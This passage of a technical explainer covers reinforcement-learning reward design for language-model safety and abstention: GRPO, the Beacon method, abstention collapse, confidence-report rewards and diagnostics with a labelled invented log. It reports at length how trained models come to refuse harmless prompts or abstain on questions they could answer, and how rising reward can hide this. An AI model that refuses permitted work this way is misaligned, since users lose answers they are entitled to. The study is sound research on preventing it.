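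For the penalty to teach anything, the group must contain both safe and unsafe responses. If each of $G$ responses is safe with probability $p$, the chance of such a mixed group is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

When a model gives a safe response to a prompt 2% of the time, a group of eight responses contains both safe and unsafe ones only about 15% of the time. Sampling 16 responses raises this to 28%, and sampling 64 raises it to 73% but takes eight times as much compute as sampling eight. The formula is symmetric, so a model that nearly always refuses a prompt has the same difficulty learning to answer it.

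This is an extreme case of a more general link between reward variance and learning speed. Subtracting the average reward from the gradient formula and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r]\big\| \;\le\; \sigma_r\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards for the prompt. If the rewards hardly vary, the gradient is small, however poor the responses are. Razin and colleagues studied this problem in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023), and found that a short supervised stage before reinforcement learning helps. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), they showed that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives that policy's responses similar scores.

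Dividing by the standard deviation helps when safe responses are rare. Suppose the reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The true gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a safe response, so it is about 13 times smaller at $p = 0.02$ than at $p = 0.5$. In large groups, the division makes the gradient proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead, which is only 3.6 times smaller. If a group of eight contains one safe response, that response gets an advantage of 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it. Removing the division to protect the difference between safe answers and refusals therefore slows learning on the prompts where safe responses are rarest.

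A larger penalty increases the reward variance only by widening the gap between flagged and unflagged responses. It adds no information about which unflagged response is best, and it adds no variance to a group in which all or none of the responses are flagged.

### Beacon

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, examined uniform groups in safety training. They trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, which write out their reasoning before answering, on harmful prompts with a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. In about half of the groups of eight responses, every response was unsafe, so the group gave no policy gradient. On difficult prompts, the unsafe responses also became more varied during training.

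The researchers explain the growing variety by the other terms in the objective, a KL penalty with strength $\beta$ and a bonus with strength $\eta$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's choices are. Among unsafe responses with equal rewards, these two terms alone lead to

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}$$

Both strengths were 1 in the experiments, so the exponent was one half. If the reference model chose between two unsafe answers with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the best policy would choose them with probabilities of 75% and 25%. Without an entropy bonus, the exponent is 1 and the probabilities aren't flattened this way, so the finding may not apply when developers leave the bonus out.

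Their method, Beacon, makes four changes to GRPO.

- It pairs the response with the highest advantage with the one with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, and drops the quarter of the pairs with the smallest differences. In a group of eight, this removes the two middle responses.
- On harmful prompts, it adds supervised training on a safe reference response, which provides a direction even when all eight sampled responses are unsafe.
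- Its reward differs by type of prompt. A harmful prompt earns the safety score alone. A harmless prompt earns the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores, so a safe but useless refusal can't get full marks.
- It adds a further KL penalty on harmless prompts only, to keep the model's behaviour there close to what it was before safety training.

The table compares Beacon with plain GRPO. The columns show the share of HarmBench prompts that got a harmful response, the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model refused, and accuracy on AIME 2024.

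| Model | Training | Harmful responses | Over-refusal | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 38.2% | 0.8% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 32.6% | 0.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Beacon | 3.2% | 1.2% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 35.1% | 0.4% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 27.7% | 2.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Beacon | 4.0% | 1.2% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | None | 57.0% | 1.2% | 49.6% |
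| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | GRPO | 31.9% | 6.4% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Beacon | 30.9% | 0.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | None | 52.3% | 0.4% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | GRPO | 18.8% | 25.6% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Beacon | 20.9% | 0.4% | 48.5% |

The side effects of plain GRPO varied widely between models. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, over-refusal rose from 0.4% to 25.6% and AIME accuracy fell by almost 10 points. On Qwen3-4B, over-refusal did not rise, but GRPO hardly made the model safer. Its rate of harmful responses fell by less than 6 points on HarmBench and rose from 8% to 32% on another test, StrongREJECT. Across the four models, over-refusal rose most where harmful responses on HarmBench fell most. This suggests that over-refusal did not rise on Qwen3-4B because the model had learned little from the safety reward, though four models are too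 few to establish a pattern.

The paper doesn't state which reward plain GRPO received in this comparison. If that reward measured only safety, nothing in it discouraged the DeepSeek model from refusing harmless prompts. Five of the six methods that used only supervised training also lowered that model's AIME score, by about 4 to 12 points, so the loss on AIME isn't specific to GRPO.

Beacon kept over-refusal at 1.2% or less on all four models. Llama Guard 3 judged which responses were harmful, and it may mistake refusal wording for safety, as other guard models of its generation do. But when GPT-6 and human annotators also rated Qwen3-8B's responses, Beacon's average error across the safety and over-refusal tests was about 2%, close to the 1.9% measured with Llama Guard.

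Tests with parts of Beacon removed show where the low over-refusal came from. On Qwen3-8B, the pair filter alone gave 10.2% over-refusal, and adding the safe reference responses raised it to 14.4%. Adding only the new reward lowered it to 6.6%, adding only the extra KL penalty lowered it to 7.8%, and adding both lowered it to 1.2%. Restoring the missing safety signal therefore increased over-refusal until the researchers also changed what the model learned from harmless prompts. (The average safety errors in the same table are hard to interpret. One row reports an average of 2.36%, but its 14.4% over-refusal would by itself contribute 3.6 points if the average covered the same four tests as elsewhere.)

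Much of Beacon's improvement on Qwen3 may come from its training data. Its safe reference responses came from the data of ThinkSafe, a supervised method. On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe had an average error of 4.5% without reinforcement learning, compared with 15.5% for plain GRPO and 1.9% for Beacon. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, however, ThinkSafe's error was 19.1% and Beacon's was 6.3%, so supervised training alone was not enough for every model.

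Chen and colleagues also tested GDPO on Qwen3-8B, which gives some direct evidence about separate normalisation in safety training. GDPO's average error was 16.1%, slightly worse than plain GRPO's 15.5%, but its over-refusal was lower, at 1.6% compared with 2.0%. Two other methods that try to restore the signal in uniform groups, NGRPO and MDP-GRPO, did no better. If all eight responses are unsafe and get the same safety score, normalising that score differently gives the policy no information about what a safe response looks like.

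## When the model stops answering

Once a model stops answering a question, training produces no more evidence about how well its answers would have scored. The most detailed work on this problem concerns abstention, where a model declines because it may be wrong rather than because the request is unsafe. The two cases are similar because a model can avoid penalties for wrong or unsafe answers by not answering.

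### A reward that charges for errors

Many tests of factual knowledge give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that such grading rewards confident guessing. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarises Kalai and colleagues' remedy as penalising errors, giving abstentions partial credit or none, and telling the model the stakes.

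The simplest rule of this kind gives +1 for a correct answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$m = q - \lambda(1-q)$$

which is positive when $q > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. An ideal agent therefore answers when its chance of being right exceeds 50% if an error costs 1 point, 82% if it costs 4.5, and 90% if it costs 9. Under the ordinary test $\lambda$ is 0, so any guess is worth making.

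This is a good argument for the rule, because it lets a developer set the model's caution with one number. But the argument applies only to an agent that picks the best action for each question separately. Che and colleagues prove that a policy trained by gradient steps can end up abstaining on every question, including ones it would almost certainly get right.

### Why the reward signal and the KL term fade together

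Suppose the policy first decides whether to answer, and answers with probability $p = \sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a number that training adjusts. The reference model has the value $v_0$. The expected reward on a question is $pm$, and $p$ changes with $v$ at the rate $p(1-p)$. The KL term contains the same factor, so the whole objective changes with $v$ at the rate

$$p(1-p)\,\big[\,m - \beta(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

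The factor in front is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand.

The KL term's pull weakens when the policy drifts far from the reference model, although developers tend to assume it keeps getting stronger. The term in brackets grows with the distance, but the factor outside shrinks much faster. For example, if the reference model answers 88% of the time, then $v_0 = 2$. With $\beta = 0.01$, the pull back towards answering is 0.005 when $v$ has fallen to 0. When $v$ has fallen to −7, the policy has moved 4.5 times as far, but the pull is about 60 times weaker.

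The total KL penalty is also limited. For this reference model, a policy that never answers has a divergence of $\log(1/0.12)$, about 2.1, so even with $\beta$ at 0.05 the penalty is only about 0.1 points. An entropy bonus wouldn't help, because its gradient fades in the same way. Che and colleagues note that a KL term with the two models swapped would keep pushing the policy toward answering, since that divergence grows without limit as answers disappear, but RLHF doesn't normally use it.

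If the policy can adjust $v$ separately for each question, training still moves it towards the ideal rule. The expression in brackets is zero at $v = v_0 + m/\beta$, which is the best policy from the formula for $\pi^*$. Where answering earns more reward than not answering, $m$ is positive and training raises $v$. The small factor makes learning slow, and the policy still makes errors on questions close to the threshold.

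### How hard questions silence easy ones

When questions share parameters, a penalty for errors on hard questions can also stop the model from answering easy ones. In an extreme case, a single $v$ sets the chance of answering for every question. Suppose the policy gets 80% of the training questions right a quarter of the time and the other 20% right 95% of the time, and an error loses 4.5 points. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725. Across the whole set, answering loses about 2.36 points on average, so every update lowers $v$ for the easy questions too. With $\beta = 0.01$, the KL term would balance this only after $v$ had fallen by more than 200, when the chance of an answer is effectively zero.

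A real model can partly tell easy questions from hard ones. In Che and colleagues' theory, $v$ is the sum of a shared bias and a term that depends on the question, which comes from a confidence signal with a limited range. Training can widen the gap between easy and hard questions, but only through the same shrinking factor, so learning to tell them apart slows down when the policy has almost stopped answering.

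For the policies that the theory covers, the collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average, the questions share a confidence signal of limited range, and abstaining is an action that the policy chooses during training. In the simulations, the average question had a 55% chance of a correct answer. With an error penalty of 1, the break-even chance is 50%, so answering every question gained points on average and the policy didn't collapse. The policy did collapse when the penalty was 4.5.

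The mean reward rises as the policy answers less often. In the 80/20 example, it is about −2.36 when the policy always answers and −0.24 when it answers a tenth of the time, and it approaches 0 as the policy stops answering. An ideal policy would answer only the easy questions and earn 0.145. A policy that answers nothing has therefore made 94% of the possible improvement, and a developer who watches only the reward curve could easily mistake it for a success.

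The curve also flattens as training continues. When $p$ is small, $v$ falls at a rate of about $2.36p$, so $p$ falls at a rate of about $2.36p^2$. Solving this gives a mean loss of roughly $1/t$ after training time $t$. The full proof, which includes the KL term and the confidence signal, gives the same rate up to logarithmic factors.

The policy can recover, because its few remaining answers gradually shift towards easy questions until answering increases the reward on average, but this can take a very long time. In one simulated setting, a policy that always took its more likely action still answered no questions after 10 million units of training time, whereas a version without the limit on the confidence signal recovered after about 10,000.

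### One answer among eight

GRPO adds a separate problem. Suppose it samples eight responses, seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The table shows how the wrong answer's advantage depends on the penalty for errors.

| Cost of an error | Reward minus group average | Standard deviation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.875 | 0.331 | −2.65 |
| 4.5 | −3.94 | 1.49 | −2.65 |

The advantage is $-\sqrt{7}$ in both rows because the penalty multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally. A single correct answer gets $+\sqrt{7}$. When answers are this rare, training behaves as if the penalty for an error were 1 point, whatever value the developer chose.

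The threshold for answering then drops to 50%, whatever threshold the rule sets. If the model gets a question right 70% of the time and the error penalty is 4.5, answering loses 0.65 points on average, so the model should abstain. But the average advantage of a lone answer is $0.4\sqrt{7}$, about +1.06, so GRPO trains the model to answer. When groups contain several answers, the update on such a question pushes the model towards abstaining. The two effects balance at roughly one answer per group, so how often the model answers these questions depends on the group size.

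GRPO also speeds up the early part of a collapse. While groups still contain several answers, the mean loss falls roughly as $1/t^2$ instead of $1/t$. A harsher penalty hardly changes the speed at that stage. In one calculation, raising the penalty for an error from 4.5 to 200 made the downward push only about 12% stronger.

Some versions of GRPO discard groups whose responses all get the same reward and sample new ones, but this doesn't help a policy that has almost stopped answering. If the policy answers one time in a thousand, over 99% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, and the algorithm has to sample about 125 groups to find a usable one. Che and colleagues show that the expected push from the reward, per sampled response, is exactly the same as without the filter.

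They tested whether the penalty is erased by listing every possible group outcome, and then training a gate with four parameters on top of a frozen Qwen2.5 model. In those runs, the size of the penalty made no difference once answers were rare, as predicted. They did not test this by training a whole language model with GRPO. The same algebra would apply to one harmful answer among seven refusals, provided all the refusals got the same reward.

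### The experiments on Qwen2.5

For their main experiment, Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They restricted the first token to two options, one for answering and one for refusing, and a refusal ended the response. This let them read the probability of answering directly from the model. On four-fifths of the training questions, the model was right 15% to 35% of the time, and on the rest it was right at least 90% of the time. The algorithm compared each reward with the average of the others in its group and did not divide by the standard deviation, so group normalisation can't explain the result.

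The researchers then tested 500 easy questions they had kept out of training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

Each run had a control with the same random draws and KL term, but with the reward's advantages on the hard questions set to zero. The median on the easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three controls, which is strong evidence that the updates on hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of training, the reward gradient on a fixed batch was 0 and the KL gradient was below $2\times10^{-10}$, whereas the reward gradient in a control was 108. The reward gradient was presumably exactly 0 because every sampled response was an abstention.

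A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model gave a less clear result. This model started out more cautious, answering only about half of its answerable questions when it could abstain. Its median fell to near zero by step 10 and stayed around 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943, but the mean reached only 0.65, so many easy questions still went unanswered. In the control, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0. The late recovery fits the theory, but one run isn't enough to tell how reliably it happens, and most developers would have stopped training long before then.

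The automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong. The researchers checked 3,600 answers by hand and found that the errors were too few to reverse any conclusion.

### Would safety refusals collapse too?

Suppose a simple safety reward gives 1 point for a helpful answer to a harmless prompt, subtracts $\lambda$ points for an answer to a harmful prompt, and gives 0 for any refusal. Refusing everything then scores higher on average than answering everything if harmful prompts make up more than $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the training set. With $\lambda = 4.5$, that threshold is 18%. Training sets can exceed it. The Qwen3Guard Technical Report, for example, describes training a model on harmful prompts alone.

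The other conditions may not hold. A model can probably tell a bomb recipe from a Linux command more easily than it can tell which of its own factual answers are right, so penalties for answering harmful prompts may suppress answers to fewer harmless ones. An ordinary refusal also doesn't depend on a single token. The model can apologize and then help, or give a safe partial answer, and these mixed responses keep supplying evidence that would be lost if the model could only answer or abstain.

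Che and colleagues say that free-form refusals remain untested. Their proof for whole responses requires separate parameters for answers and refusals. Ordinary language models don't have these, although the Qwen models collapsed anyway. The experiments used only two models, both from the Qwen family, and the researchers chose training questions so that answering everything would lose points. The theory also leaves out common features of training software, such as PPO's clipping of updates.

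Two earlier methods used the same three-way reward, and Che and colleagues report that both reduced false answers without runaway refusal. TruthRL (2025) trained with GRPO, and TIAR (2026) changed how the advantages are weighted. Che and colleagues argue that these results are consistent with their theory. Both methods set the penalty for an error at 1, so the erased penalty changes nothing, which follows from the algebra. The training questions may also have been easy enough that answering was better than abstaining on average, especially where the model could consult retrieved documents, but this is a conjecture about other people's data. Che and colleagues add that a rising mean reward doesn't rule out a collapse.

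The first condition is fairly common on difficult questions. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, uses the same +1, −1 or 0 scoring rule, and when it launched in 2025 only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. Che and colleagues infer that training on this rule would initially push at least 33 of them towards abstaining. Their inference assumes that each model abstains below a sharp confidence threshold and that the training questions are about as hard as those in the test, though a developer could include easier ones.

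### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues' remedy is to take abstention out of training. The model has to answer every question and also report its confidence $c$, a number between 0 and 1. If $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

After training, the developer shows an answer only if $c$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

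If the model has probability $q$ of answering a question correctly, the expected reward changes with the reported confidence $c$ at the rate $2(q - c)$. The factor $p(1-p)$ no longer appears because the model always answers. If it reports 95% confidence on questions it gets right 70% of the time, training lowers its reported confidence, and greater caution elsewhere doesn't weaken this correction.

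The bonus $\alpha$ for correct answers has to be larger than 1. Without the bonus, a model with accurate confidence gets an average reward of 0.79 on a question that it answers correctly 30% of the time, but it could get 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. With $\alpha = 2$, the first reward rises to 1.39 and the second stays at 1, so the model no longer gains by becoming less accurate.

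In simulations with a penalty of 4.5 and a strong confidence signal, an ideal agent answered 46.9% of questions. The policy trained on the penalty answered none, and the one trained on confidence reports answered 44.2%. When the confidence score was made flat below the answering threshold, learning stalled and the reported confidence settled at 0.7499, just below the threshold of 0.750. Training on confidence reports therefore depends on the score giving a useful gradient at every level of confidence.

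The real models also improved. In the three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of questions that cleared the threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The single 7B run ended with 98% of questions clearing the threshold and 94% accuracy. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so these results don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

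A developer could similarly train a model to report how harmful its answer would be and withhold the answer above a threshold. But this would train the model to comply with every harmful request, and anyone who bypassed the threshold would get the harmful answer. Confidence reports work better for factual errors, because a withheld wrong answer does little damage if someone gets it.

### When training never rewards abstaining

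The opposite failure, answering when the model should abstain, is more familiar. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models with PPO on about 40,000 maths problems, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This is the rule with $\lambda = 0$, so a model gains nothing by abstaining. They tested the models on questions with no answer, such as word problems with a necessary number missing. On one set of these questions, UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models ended at 1% or less.

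Some rewards discourage abstaining even more. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) subtracted 1.5 points for a wrong answer to a maths problem and 2.5 for a missing one, so even a wrong guess scores better than no answer.

To fix this, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write these versions by removing a key piece of information or making it vague. The table compares standard training with this mixed training. AMC23 is a set of competition problems.

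| Model | UMWP declined: standard | UMWP declined: mixed | GSM8K correct: standard | GSM8K correct: mixed | AMC23 correct: standard | AMC23 correct: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% | 57% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% | 15% | 12% |

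Three of the four models learned to abstain. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did so only when unanswerable problems made up 30% or more of the training set. Larger shares lowered accuracy more, and at 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

Song and colleagues also report that abstention spread to factual questions, although all the training problems were mathematical. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, up from 9% after standard training. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to reason about its own uncertainty. But the study included no answerable factual questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. Some of the lost accuracy in maths may be needless abstention, since about 13% of the o3-mini rewrites that the researchers checked were not proper unanswerable problems.

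This training specified which problems the model should answer and which it should abstain on, without penalizing errors. The best safety rewards in earlier sections similarly treated harmful and harmless prompts differently. A developer can make such distinctions when someone can label the prompts in advance. This is harder for ordinary factual questions, where the right time to abstain depends on what the particular model knows.

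### Refusal rewards for models that read documents

Labels of this kind don't prevent over-refusal, as a study of retrieval-augmented question answering shows. In this task, a search system finds documents and the model should answer only from them. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with PPO to answer when the documents contained the evidence and to output a fixed refusal when they didn't. Correct outputs gained points and incorrect ones lost the same number, which rose from 3 to 7 during training.

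One of the two versions compared also included a relevance reward, which scored how relevant the model's written reasoning was to the question and subtracted the score of the most relevant single document. The results are averages over four test sets. Distractors are irrelevant documents mixed in with the useful ones.

| Training | Refuses when evidence is missing | Wrongly refuses, no distractors | Wrongly refuses, with distractors | Correct answers, with distractors |
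|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 9.9% | 17.0% | 40.0% |
| Without relevance reward | 94.6% | 35.9% | 46.9% | 44.1% |
| With relevance reward | 90.3% | 28.2% | 36.3% | 53.5% |

Training without the relevance reward made the model much better at refusing when the evidence was missing. But when the evidence was present, wrong refusals rose to 3.6 times their original rate without distractors and 2.8 times with them. Adding the relevance reward reversed less than a third of the increase without distractors and about a third with them.

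The main reward scores wrong answers and wrong refusals the same, but it can still favour refusing because a refusal is easier to get right. Suppose the model thinks there is a 60% chance that the documents contain the evidence, and it answers correctly half the time when they do. An answer is then right 30% of the time and a refusal 40% of the time, so refusing scores better even though the evidence is probably there. If the model instead answered correctly 90% of the time when the evidence was there, an answer would be right 54% of the time and would score better than a refusal. The same reward therefore teaches a weak model to refuse more than a strong one.

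The averages combine very different results from the test sets. On BeerQA, which also supplied the training questions, wrong refusals without distractors rose from 7.5% to only 11.4% when the relevance reward was absent. On StrategyQA, where the evidence often only implies the answer, they rose from 9.2% to 64.2%, and with distractors they reached 92%. Rajapakse and de Rijke regard some extra caution as acceptable in fields such as medicine. That may be reasonable if wrong refusals increase moderately, but a system that refuses nine in ten answerable questions is of little use.

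### Collapses under length and format rewards

Penalties on the form of a response can also make a model cut its reasoning short. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems with GRPO and a bonus of up to 0.3 points for short correct answers. They also applied a length term to wrong answers, with weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 in three separate runs. By step 1,200, accuracy on MATH-500 had fallen from 88.8% to between 62% and 66%, and the average response had shrunk from 5,553 tokens to between about 900 and 1,450.

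A weight of 0.01 did as much damage as 0.10, which fits Wang's result with household-task agents, where GRPO's division turned a tiny reward term into a full-strength signal whenever nothing else varied. The theory in the paper that tested these weights is less convincing. It predicts that advantages grow without limit as response lengths become similar, but the paper also derives an advantage of exactly 1 for a group of two, whatever the lengths. The printed formula also gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, which wouldn't explain why responses shrank.

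Leaving wrong answers out of the length term helped, but one of two runs still fell to 59.6% accuracy with 591 tokens per response. The other stayed at 84.4% with 2,255. Across all the methods they compared, Lee and colleagues counted collapses in all eight runs that applied a continuous length term to wrong answers and in one of the six that didn't. Their method, ACOER, gives the bonus only to correct answers and weakens it when accuracy drops. It reached 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens per response. A developer who measures over-refusal during training could weaken a safety penalty in the same way when over-refusal rises.

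There is less evidence on format penalties. Ahmadi and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K with one reward for correct answers and two for format, one of which subtracted a point for every missing or duplicated tag. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.609. When they added five rewards drawn at random from a pool written by another language model, the score fell to 0.047, but with the best combination from the same pool it reached 0.795. The successful runs also used the format rewards, so those rewards can't have caused the drop by themselves.

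## Checking whether the intended behaviour improved

Total reward averages over prompts that the model should refuse and prompts that it should answer, so it can rise even when the model gets worse at handling the prompts it should answer. To detect this, a developer has to examine each part of the reward, measure refusals separately for each kind of prompt, and sometimes repeat the training with one thing changed.

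### What to record during training

Each response already has a preference reward and an unsafeness score before the developer combines them, so recording both takes almost no extra work. The developer needs to average each one separately for harmful, borderline and harmless prompts. The overall preference reward can fall even when training goes well, because annotators often prefer a harmful answer to the refusal that should replace it.

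Refusal rates need the same split, and are best measured every few hundred steps on a fixed set of prompts kept out of training, with labels that people have checked. With GRPO, the developer should also count the groups that contain only refusals and, separately, those that contain only answers. Both kinds of group can have a gradient of zero, even though the model should answer harmless prompts rather than refuse them.

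To measure how strongly each reward term pushes the policy, we can split GRPO's advantage in two:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma} - \lambda\,\frac{c_i - \bar c}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total reward in the group. A developer can compute the gradient twice on one batch, once with each part, to see how much of the update comes from each term. The two gradients add up to the full policy gradient, except where the algorithm clips individual tokens. Computing both takes extra computation, so a developer might do it only at each checkpoint.

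It also helps to save some good answers to harmless prompts before training starts. Once the policy refuses a prompt every time, the log contains no new answers to it, and scoring the saved ones is the easiest way to see how the scorer would have rated an answer.

### An invented log

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a model using GRPO, with groups of eight responses and a penalty weight of 4. Harmful prompts make up 40% of the training set, borderline prompts 20% and harmless prompts 40%. Every answer gets a preference reward of 1 and every refusal gets 0. The scorer flags all answers to harmful prompts, half of the answers to borderline prompts and, by mistake, 5% of the answers to harmless prompts.

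| Reading | Step 0 | Step 300 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | −0.45 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Preference reward, all prompts | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Penalty, all prompts | 1.20 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Preference reward, harmless prompts | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Refusals, harmful prompts | 50% | 90% | 98% |
| Refusals, borderline prompts | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Refusals, harmless prompts | 2% | 15% | 35% |
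| Harmless groups with only refusals | 0% | 9% | 30% |

Total reward rises throughout, but the model ends up refusing a third of harmless requests. Harmful prompts contribute 0.58 points to the rise and borderline prompts 0.14, while harmless prompts reduce it by 0.11. Some of the fall in the overall preference reward is intended. If the model had refused every harmful prompt and changed nothing else, that reward would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.55.

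The reward doesn't favour this result. An answer to a harmless prompt earns 0.8 points on average after the penalty, and a refusal earns nothing. If the policy had kept answering harmless prompts as it did at the start, its total reward at step 600 would have been 0.27 instead of 0.16. False alarms can explain only a small part of the problem, because even if the scorer always flags answers to the same 5% of harmless prompts, refusing increases the reward only on those prompts.

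The last row shows why the policy may not recover soon. If the policy refused each harmless prompt 35% of the time, only about 0.02% of groups would contain nothing but refusals. In the log, 30% of groups do, so the refusals are concentrated on particular prompts, and on those prompts the reward no longer pushes the policy towards answering.

### Telling the causes apart

The developer can test the saved answers without further training by scoring each one and a refusal of the same prompt, then recalculating the total reward for both at several penalty weights.

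Suppose a good answer to a harmless prompt earns 2 points more preference reward than a refusal, but the safety scorer wrongly gives the answer an unweighted penalty of 0.3. At a weight of 10, the refusal scores 1 point higher. At a weight of 4, the answer scores 0.8 higher. If 4 is still enough to rank harmful answers below safe ones, then 10 was too large. If the scorer had given the answer a penalty of 0.9, only a weight below about 2.2 would have kept it ahead of the refusal. That weight is probably too small for harmful prompts, so the developer needs a better scorer.

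If the answer scores higher than the refusal before normalisation, its advantage is the next thing to check. The table lists the readings to expect on harmless prompts where refusals are rising.

| Cause | Total reward of a good answer and a refusal | Advantages in mixed groups | Groups with only refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer error | Refusal higher at any weight large enough to deter harmful answers | Favour refusals | Increasing |
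| Oversized weight | Refusal higher now, but lower at a smaller weight that still deters harmful answers | Favour refusals | Increasing |
| Normalisation effect | Answer higher | Positive for refusals, or almost equal | May be few |
| Collapse into refusal | Answer higher | Almost no mixed groups left | Nearly all |
| Effect of updates on other prompts | Answer higher | Favour answers | Increasing |

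The invented run fits the last row best, and its responses to some prompts are beginning to collapse. One cause can follow another, as when a scorer error starts the refusals and a collapse comes later. After a few hundred steps, only the collapse may be visible in the log, so the early checkpoints are worth keeping.

Gradient sizes help with the normalisation row. If the penalty's contribution to the gradient is many times larger than the preference reward's, clipping and Adam can suppress what the model learns about helpfulness, even though every good answer scores above a refusal. A gradient near zero is harder to interpret, because it could mean the policy has reached its best behaviour or has stopped producing answers. Forcing the model to answer, as Che and colleagues did, can show which of these has happened.

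### Control runs

A developer can find a possible cause in the logs and test it with a control run. This means repeating the training from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, and changing only the suspected cause.

Training with the penalty weight set to zero shows whether the penalty has any effect. If the model still learns to refuse harmless prompts, the preference reward may be the cause, as it was in Mu and colleagues' first attempt with human safety comparisons.

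A finer control removes the penalty from only one class of prompts. If the developer removes it from harmless prompts, any improvement on those prompts comes mainly from eliminating false alarms. Removing it from harmful prompts is trickier, because the preference reward would then train the model to give harmful answers, which could make it more willing to answer everything. Setting the advantages on harmful prompts to zero, as Che and colleagues did with hard questions, is cleaner because those prompts then don't train the model either to answer or to refuse.

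In the invented example, suppose the controls end with these refusal rates on harmless prompts:

| Run | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Original | 35% |
| No penalty | 3% |
| No penalty on harmless prompts | 31% |
| Zero advantages on harmful and borderline prompts | 6% |

The penalty accounts for 32 points of over-refusal, about 4 from false alarms on harmless prompts and about 29 from updates on the other prompts. A more accurate scorer would therefore help little, and adding harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones would help more. The two effects may not add up this closely in practice, because a model that already refuses a prompt can't become much more likely to refuse it.

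Replacing the scorer is a fair test only if the new scores are on a similar scale to the old ones. If they are half as large, the penalty is halved too, so the developer should adjust $\lambda$ until both scorers penalise a set of clearly harmful answers by the same amount. The two cost models that Pandit and colleagues compared were not on similar scales.

To test the effect of normalisation, the developer keeps every reward the same and changes only the advantage calculation, as Wang did with the household-task agents. Removing GRPO's division changes the size of the gradients, so a run can look better simply because the model has changed less. Comparing checkpoints at a similar KL divergence from the reference model, as well as at the same step, helps control for this.

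One run per setting is often too few. Lee and colleagues had two runs without a length term on wrong answers that ended almost 25 points apart in accuracy. If repeats of one setting vary that much, a difference of a few points between settings is not evidence that one is better.

### How over-refusal tests work

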